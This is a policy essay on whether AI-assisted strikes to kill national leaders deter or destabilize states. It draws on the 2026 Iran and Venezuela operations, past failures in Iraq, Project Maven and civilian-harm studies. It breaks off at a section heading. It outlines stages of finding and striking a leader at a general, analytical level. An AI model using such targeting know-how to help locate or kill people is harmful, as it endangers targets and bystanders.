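# Would AI-Enabled Precision Strikes on Leaders Deter States or Destabilize Them?

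## What a leadership strike is and how it could deter or destabilize

A leadership strike is an attack meant to kill or capture the people who direct a state or an armed group. Military writers usually call it decapitation, which Washington Examiner's *How does US-Israeli strategy of decapitation fit into international law?* (2026) defines as "the deliberate targeting of political and military leadership". Open Magazine's *The Decapitation Doctrine* includes any use of physical force to remove the top leadership of a hostile state, dead or alive. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* notes that scholars and officials have also used the terms assassination and targeted killing. The choice of term tends to imply a judgment, because "assassination" suggests a crime and "targeted killing" suggests an act of war.

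Two operations against national leaders in 2026 made a specialist subject urgent. On January 3 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and on February 28 a strike on a compound in Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions*. During the war with Iran, Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a new, classified platform for AI-enabled targeting. Such targeting uses machine learning to sift surveillance data, identify and locate people, and propose or guide strikes.

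### Who the target is

A head of state or government can start or end a war, so a threat to that person can directly affect that decision. Military commanders mostly carry out others' decisions. When American fighters shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's plane in 1943, Japan lost its best-known naval commander, but the government that had chosen the war was still in place.

Scientists and technical officials have even less say in whether a state goes to war. Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists to slow the country's nuclear program, but an attacker can expect such killings to cause delay at most. Michael DiCianna, a research fellow who defends some assassinations in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concedes that Iran would keep training physicists to replace those killed.

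The remaining targets are leaders of armed groups, such as Osama bin Laden of al-Qaeda. The United States and Israel have had the most practice with this kind of target. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, distinguished such leaders from state officials after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Soleimani worked with militant groups across the Middle East, but Cronin (2020) stressed in *The Age of Open Assassination* that he was also a senior official of a sovereign state with which the United States was not at war. According to a Lawfare analysis of the Iran war, this distinction is fading. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, announced a standing program for killing Iranian officials, whereas heads of government had previously ordered such strikes case by case. The United States had run such programs before, but against members of designated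 terrorist organizations.

The distinction matters for evidence as well as for law. Most of the experience is with killing leaders of armed groups, whereas a state has ministries, an army and usually some rule for replacing its leader. A commentary in the Miami Herald argues that the political bar is higher when the target is a state, because disrupting an enemy's operations, making its government collapse and making that government easier to bargain with are different outcomes.

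### What the attacker wants

Attackers have had several aims in these operations, sometimes all at once. *Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer, 2001), a RAND Corporation study of some 24 cases since the Second World War, sorts the aims of American attacks into four categories.

The most modest aim of a leadership strike is to degrade the enemy's ability to fight. A slain commander's replacement may be less able, and a commander who survives by moving between hiding places sees less of the battlefield and communicates badly. A second aim is to depose a regime. A Just Security article describes the killing of Khamenei as an attempt to enable regime change or collapse, which went well beyond disrupting military command.

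A third aim is to coerce whoever remains in charge. Hosmer describes several ways a strike could lead to a change of policy. The successor may hold views more acceptable to the attacker. A leader who survives may give in to avoid another attack. A leader's death may also set off a struggle over the succession (the replacement of a dead or removed leader) that leaves the new leadership in need of a respite from the war. The fourth aim is to deter other governments or groups that might be planning something similar. American officials wanted the 1998 cruise missile attack on bin Laden in Afghanistan to show that terrorists had "no place to hide".

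These aims can conflict. A government that wants an enemy to surrender needs someone with the authority to do it. During the Second World War, American planners considered a proposal to bomb the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. Hosmer judges that Emperor Hirohito's death might have significantly delayed Japan's surrender and led to the deaths of many Americans. Trying to depose a ruler can also make him harder to coerce, because he gains little by making concessions if he believes the attacker means to remove him anyway.

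### Threats, promises and the pressure to go first

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm in response. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Summary Report of Deterrence and Non State Actors* (2021) describes it as influencing the "decision calculus of adversary leaders", usually by threatening punishment and sometimes by making the action look unlikely to succeed. In Hosmer's reading, the possibility that coalition armies would march on Baghdad helped deter Saddam Hussein from using weapons of mass destruction in the 1991 Gulf War. Most deterrent threats are aimed at a country's army, cities or economy, and affect its leader indirectly. Much of the appeal of threatening a leadership strike is that it would directly harm the person deciding whether to act.

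Compellence is the use of threats or force to make someone change what they are already doing. NATO's bombing of Slobodan Milosevic's residences in 1999 was part of an effort to make the Yugoslav president accept the alliance's terms over Kosovo. Compellence overlaps with deterrence. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) observes that compelling an enemy to stop an action can equally well be described as deterring the enemy from continuing it. Claims that leadership strikes compel are easier to test than claims that they deter, because a government visibly backs down when compellence works, while nothing happens when deterrence works. An Atlantic Council analysis notes that an observer can attribute the absence of an attack to the threat. That conclusion can be wrong, because the other side may never have planned to attack.

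Neither kind of threat works unless the target also believes an assurance, a promise that Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* words as "if you comply, I will not harm you." During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy paired his demand that the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles with a pledge not to invade Cuba. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have concentrated on credible threats and neglected assurances, and that a challenger's power and its reputation for restraint determine whether others believe its assurances.

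*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Reid Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which steps that make a threat more severe and believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. This dilemma seems likely to be severe for leadership strikes. To show that it can kill a president, a state has to show that it can locate him, and it will still be able to do so after he complies.

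Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. Europe lacked it in July 1914, when, according to RAND, Germany, Russia and France all wanted to strike before their enemies could because many people believed that an attacking army would overwhelm a defending one. The ability to kill an enemy's leaders in the first hour of a war might create a similar incentive, if the side that moves second risks having nobody left to give orders.

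Preemption is attacking because a state believes the other side is about to attack. The standard case is Israel's assault on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. A preventive strike answers a threat that the attacker expects to grow, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. RAND separates the two by motive. The preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. In both cases, a government is more tempted to strike when it is more certain that an attack is coming and when moving first brings a larger military advantage. The expected political damage can outweigh these incentives, as it did in October 1973, when Israel decided not to preempt Egypt despite considerable military reasons to do so.

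### Before the strike, after it, and among the states that watch

A single leadership strike can have both deterrent and destabilizing effects at three points, and much of the disagreement about these strikes comes from people looking at different points.

A leader has a strong reason to hold back if he believes the threat of a strike and also believes that good behavior will keep him alive. If he doubts that good behavior will protect him, the same threat gives him reason to hide or attack instead. Enrique Dans, a Spanish scholar of technology writing for CEPA, expects leaders who feel hunted to hide, disconnect and delegate to "increasingly small and opaque circles". He thinks this often produces more paranoia rather than more deterrence. In a crisis, a frightened leader might also order an attack while he still can.

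A dead leader can no longer be deterred, and what happens after the strike depends on the successor and on the urge to retaliate. The new leadership may be more pliable or too busy with internal quarrels to keep fighting, but it may also be as committed as the old one, or angrier. In 1956 France hijacked an aircraft to seize Ahmed Ben Bella, a leader of the Algerian independence movement. Hosmer considers this a major blunder because it made both the movement and the states backing it more militant. Retaliation can also fall on people who had no part in the attack. After the SS general Reinhard Heydrich died following an assassination attempt in 1942, German forces carried out massive reprisals against Czechoslovak civilians. The murder of Europe's Jews, which he had helped plan, continued.

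Some governments that were never targets may conclude that aggression has become personally dangerous for their leaders. Others may learn how to carry out such strikes themselves. An analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2026) said China could learn from the campaign against Iran how to break Taiwan's chain of command during an invasion, though he or she thought the campaign might yet become a cautionary tale. In December 2025, before either of the 2026 operations, Taiwan's government disclosed a plan for military units to fight on without waiting for orders if an attack killed their commanders or cut them off.

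Taiwan's plan is a form of pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to use weapons if the leadership is killed or cut off. An enemy who knows that the shooting will continue has less to gain from killing the president, which should discourage the attempt. But pre-delegation also leaves the decision to fire with more people, who know less about the wider situation and could mistake a broken radio link for the death of the leadership.

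### The restraint argument and the case against it

The restraint argument holds that leaders who can be killed cheaply and precisely will start fewer wars and behave better. It starts from the old complaint that rulers choose the wars in which conscripts die. Simon Laird, a libertarian essayist, argues in *Assassinating Foreign Leaders* that killing the dictator who began a war is plainly better than killing a thousand of his 18-year-old soldiers, and that national leaders who "took a personal risk in wars" would be less likely to start them. Laird would also target top generals and would exempt only people attending diplomatic talks. The commentator Richard Hanania (2026) makes a practical case in *In Praise of Trump's Leader-Decapitation Strategy*, contending that the United States is good at removing particular leaders so long as it does not try to rebuild the country afterward, and that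 the wide war many people predicted after Soleimani's death never came. DiCianna's essay for CEPA describes how the effect might spread below the top. A promotion is less attractive when a strike killed the last person in the job, and a regime that is busy hunting for traitors has less energy to spend abroad.

Opponents expect the same strikes to produce more hardline governments and more dangerous crises. Dans grants in his CEPA article that the killings are technically impressive but thinks they seldom settle the underlying conflict and often bring martyrdom or more extreme successors. Three weeks into the Iran war, Daniel DePetris of the think tank Defense Priorities published *Killing Iran's leaders has strengthened the regime* (2026). Fear of a strike also gives a government reason to disperse its weapons, loosen control over them or fire first. The tools for such strikes are spreading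 too, with drones, facial recognition and small satellites within reach of minor powers and armed groups. Cronin argues that the old norm against assassination protected strong states most, because assassination is a favorite tactic of the weak. On that view, a powerful country that openly kills foreign officials helps make its own officials acceptable targets.

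## How AI changes the finding and striking of a leader

The restraint argument is based on the assumption that a state can now kill an enemy leader cheaply and precisely. For decades, even the United States almost always failed to kill the enemy leaders it attacked. American fighters were able to kill Admiral Yamamoto in 1943 because codebreakers had read his travel plans. In 2001, Hosmer counted this as the only direct American attack that had killed a major enemy leader.

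### The record in Iraq before AI

In the 1991 Gulf War, American stealth aircraft dropped 244 laser-guided bombs on Baghdad. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad*, lists 126 of them under leadership targets, including 42 on presidential sites. Air Force records count 213 of the 244 (87 percent) as landing on or near the aimpoint, but none killed Saddam Hussein. Because these figures count bombs on buildings, they do not show how many times the coalition tried to kill Saddam himself. The heaviest leadership attack in the city came on the last day of the war, when 21 bombs fell on the empty headquarters of his Ba'ath party.

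Saddam had moved into ordinary houses in residential districts, which he correctly assumed the coalition would not bomb. He rarely slept in one for more than a night, and he sometimes got around Baghdad in a truck or an old taxi. Hosmer reports conflicting accounts of how close the bombs came. Saddam's former head of military intelligence said the nearest fell ten kilometers away, while Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, understood that aircraft had hit the vehicles directly in front of and behind Saddam's in a convoy.

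By 2003 the weapons were much better. Guided munitions made up 8 percent of the bombs dropped in 1991 and nearly two-thirds of those that American and British forces dropped in the 2003 invasion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*. The United States launched 50 air strikes against Iraqi leaders during that invasion, and none killed its intended target. American officials gave The New York Times the same tally a year later, according to Dawn's *US air strikes on Iraq failed says paper*. Fifty failures are hard to blame on bad luck, because even if each strike had had only a 6 percent chance of success, the chance of all 50 failing would have been about one in 22.

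The bombs mostly hit their targets, but the crews had the wrong locations. American intelligence tracked some leaders through their satellite phones, which reported a position accurate only to within 100 meters, so a caller could be anywhere in an area larger than four soccer fields. Analysts also had to guess who was holding the phone. The informants they used to check the phone data were wrong too. According to Slate, the Americans bombed what they thought was a bunker in the hope of killing Saddam, and inspectors later found that no bunker had ever existed there. In April, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a restaurant where he was supposedly meeting his sons. The bombs killed 18 people, but not Saddam or his sons.

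Forty of the 55 most wanted Iraqis were dead or in custody by mid-November 2003, but all of them died, were captured or surrendered after major combat had officially ended. Better bombs had done nothing to help locate a particular person, a problem AI might help solve.

### From collecting data to checking who died

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from military strikes, divides the process of finding and striking a target into six stages in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario built on technology that militaries already use. If the target is a leader who keeps moving, the attacker also has to predict where he will be.

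The first step is collecting data, which still depends heavily on spies and hackers. AI can watch more cameras than any team of analysts, but someone has to break into the camera network first. The fullest public account of how Israel collected data in Iran is a Washington Post article from March 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. Israel recruited insiders in the regime and broke into thousands of systems, including street cameras, payment platforms and databases of the fallback sites where leaders would gather in an emergency. Iran made this easier by routing the country's internet traffic, including its officials' own messages, through central hubs so that it could cut its citizens off. Israel had hacked the road cameras near the supreme leader's compound years earlier, according to a Financial Times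 report cited in Williams (2026), *'Thought they'd never be caught'*.

AI seems to have made the largest difference in the second task, combining all this material. A payment record or a few seconds of traffic video reveals little alone, but thousands of them together may show that a certain bodyguard's car visits the same street every Tuesday. Raz Zimmt, an Iran researcher who once served in Israeli military intelligence, told the Post that AI let Israel use data that had been "previously impossible to process". The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, which shows drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one display. But combining more data does not remove the danger that some of it was planted. Human Rights Watch thought it possible that Iraqi leaders in 2003 deliberately misled the Americans who were listening to their phones.

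Identifying a person means deciding that a face, a voice or a phone belongs to the target. A head of state should be easier to recognize than an unknown fighter, because the attacker already knows his face, family and staff. In the Airwars scenario, by contrast, software gives an unknown man a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy army, based partly on machine-translated social media posts, and an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. But many leaders avoid phones altogether, so an attacker may have to follow a leader's guards and infer that he is with them.

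The attacker then has to predict the leader's movements. Harry Soyster, who headed the Pentagon's intelligence agency during the 1991 war, said it was possible to learn where Saddam had been and even where he was, but "what you need to know is where he's going to be". In 1989 American teams watched the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega around the clock but lost him just before the invasion because he used decoy convoys and false messages.

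Faster analysis reduces how far ahead an attacker must predict a leader's location, but only up to a point. The Israeli jets that killed Khamenei took off two hours and five minutes before their missiles struck, according to a New York Times report that Williams cites. If software cut the analysis before such a flight from six hours to five minutes, the total delay would fall from about eight hours to a little over two. Even instant analysis would then save only five more minutes, because the rest of the delay is flying time, and the leader has to stay put for all of it.

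The attackers could predict unusually well when Khamenei would meet his closest advisers. Israel had monitored their almost weekly meetings for much of the previous year, and it learned at the last minute that they had moved the February 28 meeting from the evening to the morning. A few days later, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to meet to discuss his successor, but the clerics had met online. An Israeli defense official said afterward that the bombing was meant to prevent the meeting, not to kill them.

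Faster software does not replace the political judgment needed to decide on a strike. Before the June 2025 war, Israeli officials raised the idea of killing Khamenei's inner circle but dropped it because they had agreed with Washington to put Iran's nuclear program first. Near the end of the 1991 war, American planners had what their air commander called "very good" intelligence on Saddam's location, but he evaded attack because he was in a residential area. In 2003 the defense secretary reportedly had to personally approve any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, and software modeled the likely damage. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that commanders nevertheless failed to make adequate estimates for all of the leadership strikes, because they believed they had no time. Quicker analysis could give commanders that time, but it could also lead them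 to strike sooner, with an officer approving any recommendation that appears on the screen.

To strike a leader, an attacker needs a weapon within reach. Israel mostly used missiles from fighter jets and drones that patrolled constantly over Iran after the opening attacks had crippled Iranian air defenses. Baghdad in 1991 was so well defended that only stealth aircraft and cruise missiles attacked its center. Air defenses, bad weather and human error disrupted the plans, and the stealth pilots recorded 96 times when they did not release their bombs.

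Checking who died is the last step, and it can take longer than the attack. After the restaurant strike in 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought the bombs had killed Saddam. A senior American official told Human Rights Watch that the damage assessment system was "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. That probably helps explain how the number of failed strikes reached 50. Software can compare pictures of a building before and after an explosion, but learning who was inside usually takes an informant, an intercepted call or an announcement by the enemy. In 2026 President Trump declared Khamenei dead on the night of the strike, and Iranian officials denied it until state television confirmed it the next morning.

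### What AI did, and what people say it did

There is reasonably good evidence that Israel used AI to search stolen data for signs of where Iranian leaders were. Several Israeli officials described the platform to the Post, and some called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. But the officials spoke anonymously about a classified system during a war, and a government hunting its enemies has reasons to exaggerate what its methods can do. They did not say that the platform picked the targets, decided when to strike or gave the order.

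Readers can easily give AI too much credit for the strike that killed an Iranian general in 2025. On June 13, an Israeli missile killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A former senior Israeli officer briefed on the operation told the Post that Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. The newspaper presented this as an early glimpse of the new capabilities. The officer's account shows that Israel had very recent intelligence and a weapon it could redirect in flight, but a spy with a radio could in principle have supplied the same intelligence, so it remains unclear what software contributed.

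American claims need similar care. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that an officer viewed the target on its display. The figure is also weak evidence about killing leaders, because the United States and Israel had given that mission to Israel. Trump attributed Khamenei's death to "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems" and later boasted that satellites could read the name on a person's badge, but that boast does not describe the operation.

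AI's role is clearer in one earlier leadership operation, where it detected a nearby vehicle rather than the leader. When American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven's image-recognition software flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the men inside were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

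Israeli officials attributed part of the 2026 strike's success to the Iranian leaders' own behavior. Negotiations had broken off, the United States had finished its largest buildup in the region in two decades, and many Iranian commanders had died in the opening strike of the 2025 war eight months earlier. Khamenei and his senior advisers still met above ground in central Tehran, although there were bunkers and tunnels beneath the complex. "Nobody can explain it," one official said. Williams reports that Khamenei had apparently refused to disappear from public view as an act of defiance, though he had reportedly used a bunker during the 2025 war. If he had used one again, the same intelligence might not have been enough to kill him.

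Israel's military counted more than 250 other senior Iranian officials killed in the first month of the war. The contrast with none in 50 attempts is striking, but the Israeli figure is not a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts. It also includes many people less heavily guarded than a supreme leader. Israel was flying over Iran almost freely and had years of stolen data, so the difference between the two campaigns does not measure the effect of AI.

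### Why the slowest step matters most

A leadership strike succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the probability that a step works if all the steps above it have worked.

| Step | Older methods | Perfect analysis | Control of the air | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies or hacked devices pick up the leader's trail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
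| Analysts notice it in time | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The leader is still there when the weapon arrives | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The strike wins approval and gets through | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The weapon kills him | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.9% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |

In this example, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds with older methods. A flawless AI analyst would make success two and a half times as likely, but about 43 out of 44 attempts would still fail, because the leader has usually moved on and the aircraft usually cannot get through. Control of the air would raise the chance of success more, even with the old analysts, because aircraft could get through more easily and a drone already overhead could fire within minutes of a sighting, leaving the leader less time to move.

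The largest gain comes from having both, which is roughly what Israel had in 2026. Against an enemy with working air defenses, an attacker with the same software would get results closer to those in the second column. AI could do better than that column suggests if it also improved prediction, for example by learning a leader's habits from months of camera footage. But a leader can change his habits, and some of the most valuable facts, such as a meeting moved to the morning, may not be predictable from any pattern.

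### How precise the strikes are

A bomb can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill people other than the target. Human Rights Watch found that 42 civilians died in four of the 50 failed strikes of 2003. According to Williams, the strike that killed Khamenei also killed his daughter, daughter-in-law, son-in-law and infant granddaughter. His son Mojtaba was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into a garden next to the house.

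The worst known error of the 2026 war came on its first day, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) put the dead at 168 or more, including over 100 children younger than 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. These facts are consistent with an out-of-date target file, though they do not prove that one was to blame or that AI was involved. The school was not a leadership target, but the case matters here because even a very accurate missile will hit the wrong building if it is given the wrong target.

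Evidence on whether AI makes such mistakes rarer is thin. The most direct attempt to measure this is Shabibi's study for Airwars, published on November 18, 2026, with a version in The Intercept titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Airwars recorded reports of civilian deaths or injuries in about one strike in seven before the software arrived and in more than one in five afterward.

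Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths are due to the rate rising to just over 0.5. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so AI may have caused some of the growth in strikes. If so, a system could make each strike more accurate and still increase total civilian deaths.

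The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before the software arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules alone could explain a higher toll per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, and the study has no similar country without Maven to compare with Somalia. The study does undercut any confident claim that the technology had already made American strikes safer for civilians. Palantir responded by calling its software "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians" but offered no figures that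 would settle the matter.

The early software also performed badly in unfamiliar places. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, reported that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The systems of 2026 are surely much better, and these figures are not specific to Somalia, but they show that the American military sent such software to war zones before it was reliable. American strikes can still kill many civilians. The Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), though Airwars does not describe either as an attack on a leader.

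### What a cheap strike costs

The missile is a small part of what these strikes require, though people who call them cheap usually compare its price with the price of a war. Israel spent decades building its organization for targeted killing and several years breaking into Iranian networks. It needed recruits inside the regime who risked execution, a large intelligence staff, and fighter jets that could fly for two hours and arrive safely. Iran's air defenses had to be out of action before Israel could keep drones over Iranian cities. The United States also helped plan the war and fought in it from the first day.

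Some of this spending would have taken place anyway, because the same aircraft also bombed missile batteries and nuclear sites, so how much to attribute to the leadership campaign is a matter of judgment. The average cost per target also falls as the number of targets grows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that access and control of the air cost $10 billion and each strike then costs $5 million. Killing one leader would cost just over $10 billion. Killing 250 people would cost $45 million each, and each further target would add only $5 million.

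So a strike can be cheap for a government that has already paid for the intelligence and access it needs, and that government may be tempted to keep adding targets. Ariel Levite, an Israeli security expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that Israel had turned an "occasional operational necessity" into a strategy. A government that starts with no agents, no hacked cameras and no way past the enemy's air defenses cannot pose the same threat just by buying a missile and a software license.

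Access to intelligence on leaders also declines as they take precautions. Iran restricted the phones of its leaders' guards in 2025 after suspecting that Israel was tracking them, and Israeli officials admitted that this set back their intelligence gathering. They said the setback was temporary because a guard who cannot carry a phone on duty will check it as soon as his shift ends.

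## The argument that personal danger would restrain leaders

The argument that personal danger would restrain rulers is older than the use of AI to find them. Better targeting technology strengthens the argument by increasing the risk to leaders, but it does not show that leaders in danger act with more restraint.

### Who makes the argument

In *Peace through political assassination?*, the economist Eli Dourado suggested offering bounties on enemy leaders instead of going to war with their countries. The United States had offered about $25 million for information leading to the capture of bin Laden and other senior al-Qaeda figures. Dourado thought this might persuade an occasional defector to talk, but was far too little to make anyone start a company to hunt for bin Laden. He guessed that about $1 billion would have been enough, which was still much less than the American government spent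 on its own search. Hunters who broke strict rules meant to protect bystanders could lose the bounty.

Dourado expected military budgets to plunge and politicians to become "less belligerent" if many governments adopted the bounty system. He suggested two reasons why none had: the armed forces would lose much of their funding if private hunters could do their work, and politicians benefit from a tacit agreement not to target one another, much as armies once agreed not to target officers. He acknowledged that all this was intuition and that nobody could know whether bounties would work without trying them.

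Laird shares this suspicion of politicians, and considers the United Nations' position on assassinating leaders self-serving because it protects national leaders. To the objection that America's enemies would respond in kind, he answers that Iran and al-Qaeda have already tried to kill American presidents. This only partly answers the objection, because enemies that have made a few attempts could try harder, and other governments could begin making them.

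In an essay published on March 7, 2026, a week after Khamenei's death, Hanania relies more on recent history than on incentives. When Trump had Soleimani killed in 2020, Joe Biden said Trump had "tossed a stick of dynamite into a tinderbox", but Iran fired a few missiles at American bases and did little else. Israel later killed a series of leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group backed by Iran, and Hanania writes that Israel's northern border had been relatively stable since. These cases are evidence about what happens after a leader dies, but they do not show that any living leader gave up a war because he feared for his life. Hanania also acknowledges that the strategy might go "terribly wrong".

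By November 2026 officials in Washington were making a version of the argument, though to compel Iran rather than deter it. NBC News reported on November 24 that the Trump administration was debating whether to kill more Iranian leaders. In the passage that Political Wire's *Trump Officials Debating Targeting Iran’s Leaders* (2026) quotes, supporters said that new strikes could allow Trump to end the war and would show the remaining leaders that the United States "can find, target and kill its leaders at any time".

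Other officials thought new strikes would make the surviving leaders more stubborn and damage American credibility in later talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran*. They also feared that Iran would retaliate against American officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders* reports that some military leaders gave the same warning. Trump had not made a final decision and had suggested that he might wait until after the new year to take any major new action.

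Dourado, Laird and Hanania do not base their arguments on AI. Dourado would use money to recruit people who can find the target, and bribing a bodyguard does not require software. The American officials' argument is more closely related to AI, because the ability to find a leader at any time depends on surveillance and therefore on the tools that sift the data, but the published accounts of their debate do not mention AI either. "At any time" is also an exaggeration, since even Israel in 2026 needed hacked devices, informants, control of the air and a target who stayed where he was.

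### Whether a cheap threat is believable

A leader can ignore a threat if he doubts that the other side will carry it out. The traditional advice is to remove that doubt by making it hard to back down. The deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling gave the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it cannot retreat. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany who could not have won a ground war against the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders knew that killing them would draw the United States into the war.

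The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) that drones might reverse this logic. She wrote that carrying out a threat can take lives, money and political will. Ground troops require a lot of all three, and one soldier in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and carried no pilot. Sending an army shows that a government is willing to start a fight, but the enemy may reasonably expect voters to tire of it. A government using drones loses almost nothing by continuing, so it can plausibly threaten to continue for years.

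Zegart then surveyed 259 experienced foreign military officers taking classes at the U.S. National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that expensive threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones can demonstrate resolve because a country can keep using them. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she also thinks that the certainty of precise punishment can change an adversary's psychology, which is the part of her case closest to the restraint argument. A ruler may doubt that bombing his country will hurt him personally, but he would find it harder to dismiss the threat of a drone that can wait above his house.

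The survey is useful because military officers know more about threats than the students and members of the public who usually answer such questions. But they were giving opinions in a classroom, under no threat. Militaries that send officers to American war colleges are mostly on decent terms with the United States, so the officers' answers may be a poor guide to thinking in Tehran or Pyongyang. Officers also advise presidents on these decisions rather than making them.

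Zegart's claims were about a future generation of drones, essentially pilotless fighter jets, and mainly about states that have them threatening states that do not. She expected opponents to develop countermeasures. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* adds that several sides in a conflict are likely to have long-endurance drones as the technology spreads. If the target can respond with its own drones, the country making the threat also faces risk.

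The main objection to Zegart's view comes from Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, which the political scientist Todd Sechser reviews in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Chamberlain argues that the United States has reduced the sacrifice that using force requires by relying on volunteers, contractors, drones and borrowed money. When force requires little sacrifice, even a government that cares very little about a dispute can threaten it, so the threat is weak evidence of how much the government cares. Chamberlain finds that American attempts at compellence succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward.

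Sechser is not persuaded by these figures, which come from only 19 cases, 11 during the Cold War and eight after it. If threats had worked equally well in both periods, a difference this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. He also doubts three of the six Cold War successes:

- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons through India's prime minister, who denied ever passing the message on.
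- In 1970, American ships in the Mediterranean supposedly made Syria end its invasion of Jordan. Sechser attributes the retreat to broken-down tanks and fierce Jordanian resistance.
- In 1972, the United States heavily bombed North Vietnam, which signed a peace agreement shortly afterward. But North Vietnam had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier.

Counting these as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to three in 11 (27 percent), nearly the same as the later rate of two in eight (25 percent). Sechser concedes that all three cases are ambiguous. His revised figures do not support the idea that costly threats work better, but they do not show that cheap ones work well either, since both success rates are low.

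Sechser also objects to the theory itself. If the United States can use force with little sacrifice, it is hard to see why anyone would doubt that it will. Chamberlain answers that rulers such as Saddam Hussein expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". Sechser thinks this shows that the relevant kind of force required too much sacrifice. Beating a stubborn government could require a long ground war. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, could see how far the Americans were willing to go.

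Unlike a ground war, a leadership strike requires the attacker to stay committed only until the missile lands, so the ruler cannot hold out until the attacker gives up. Chamberlain's objection therefore seems weaker against this kind of threat, as long as the strike really demands little of the attacker.

Killing a state's leaders is risky if that state can retaliate. Nerozzi reported in *Trump contemplates assassinating more Iranian leaders* (2026) that Trump said in July 2026 that he might kill a third "level" of Iran's leadership if the conflict continued, and added that he "may be gone too". An Iranian official who heard that remark could wonder whether Trump would go through with it. When strikes are easy, leaders also learn little from them about what the attacker wants. A government that can kill easily might do so over a nuclear test or over a minor provocation, and a leader who cannot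 tell which would prompt a strike has less reason to give up the test.

### When the danger outweighs the gain

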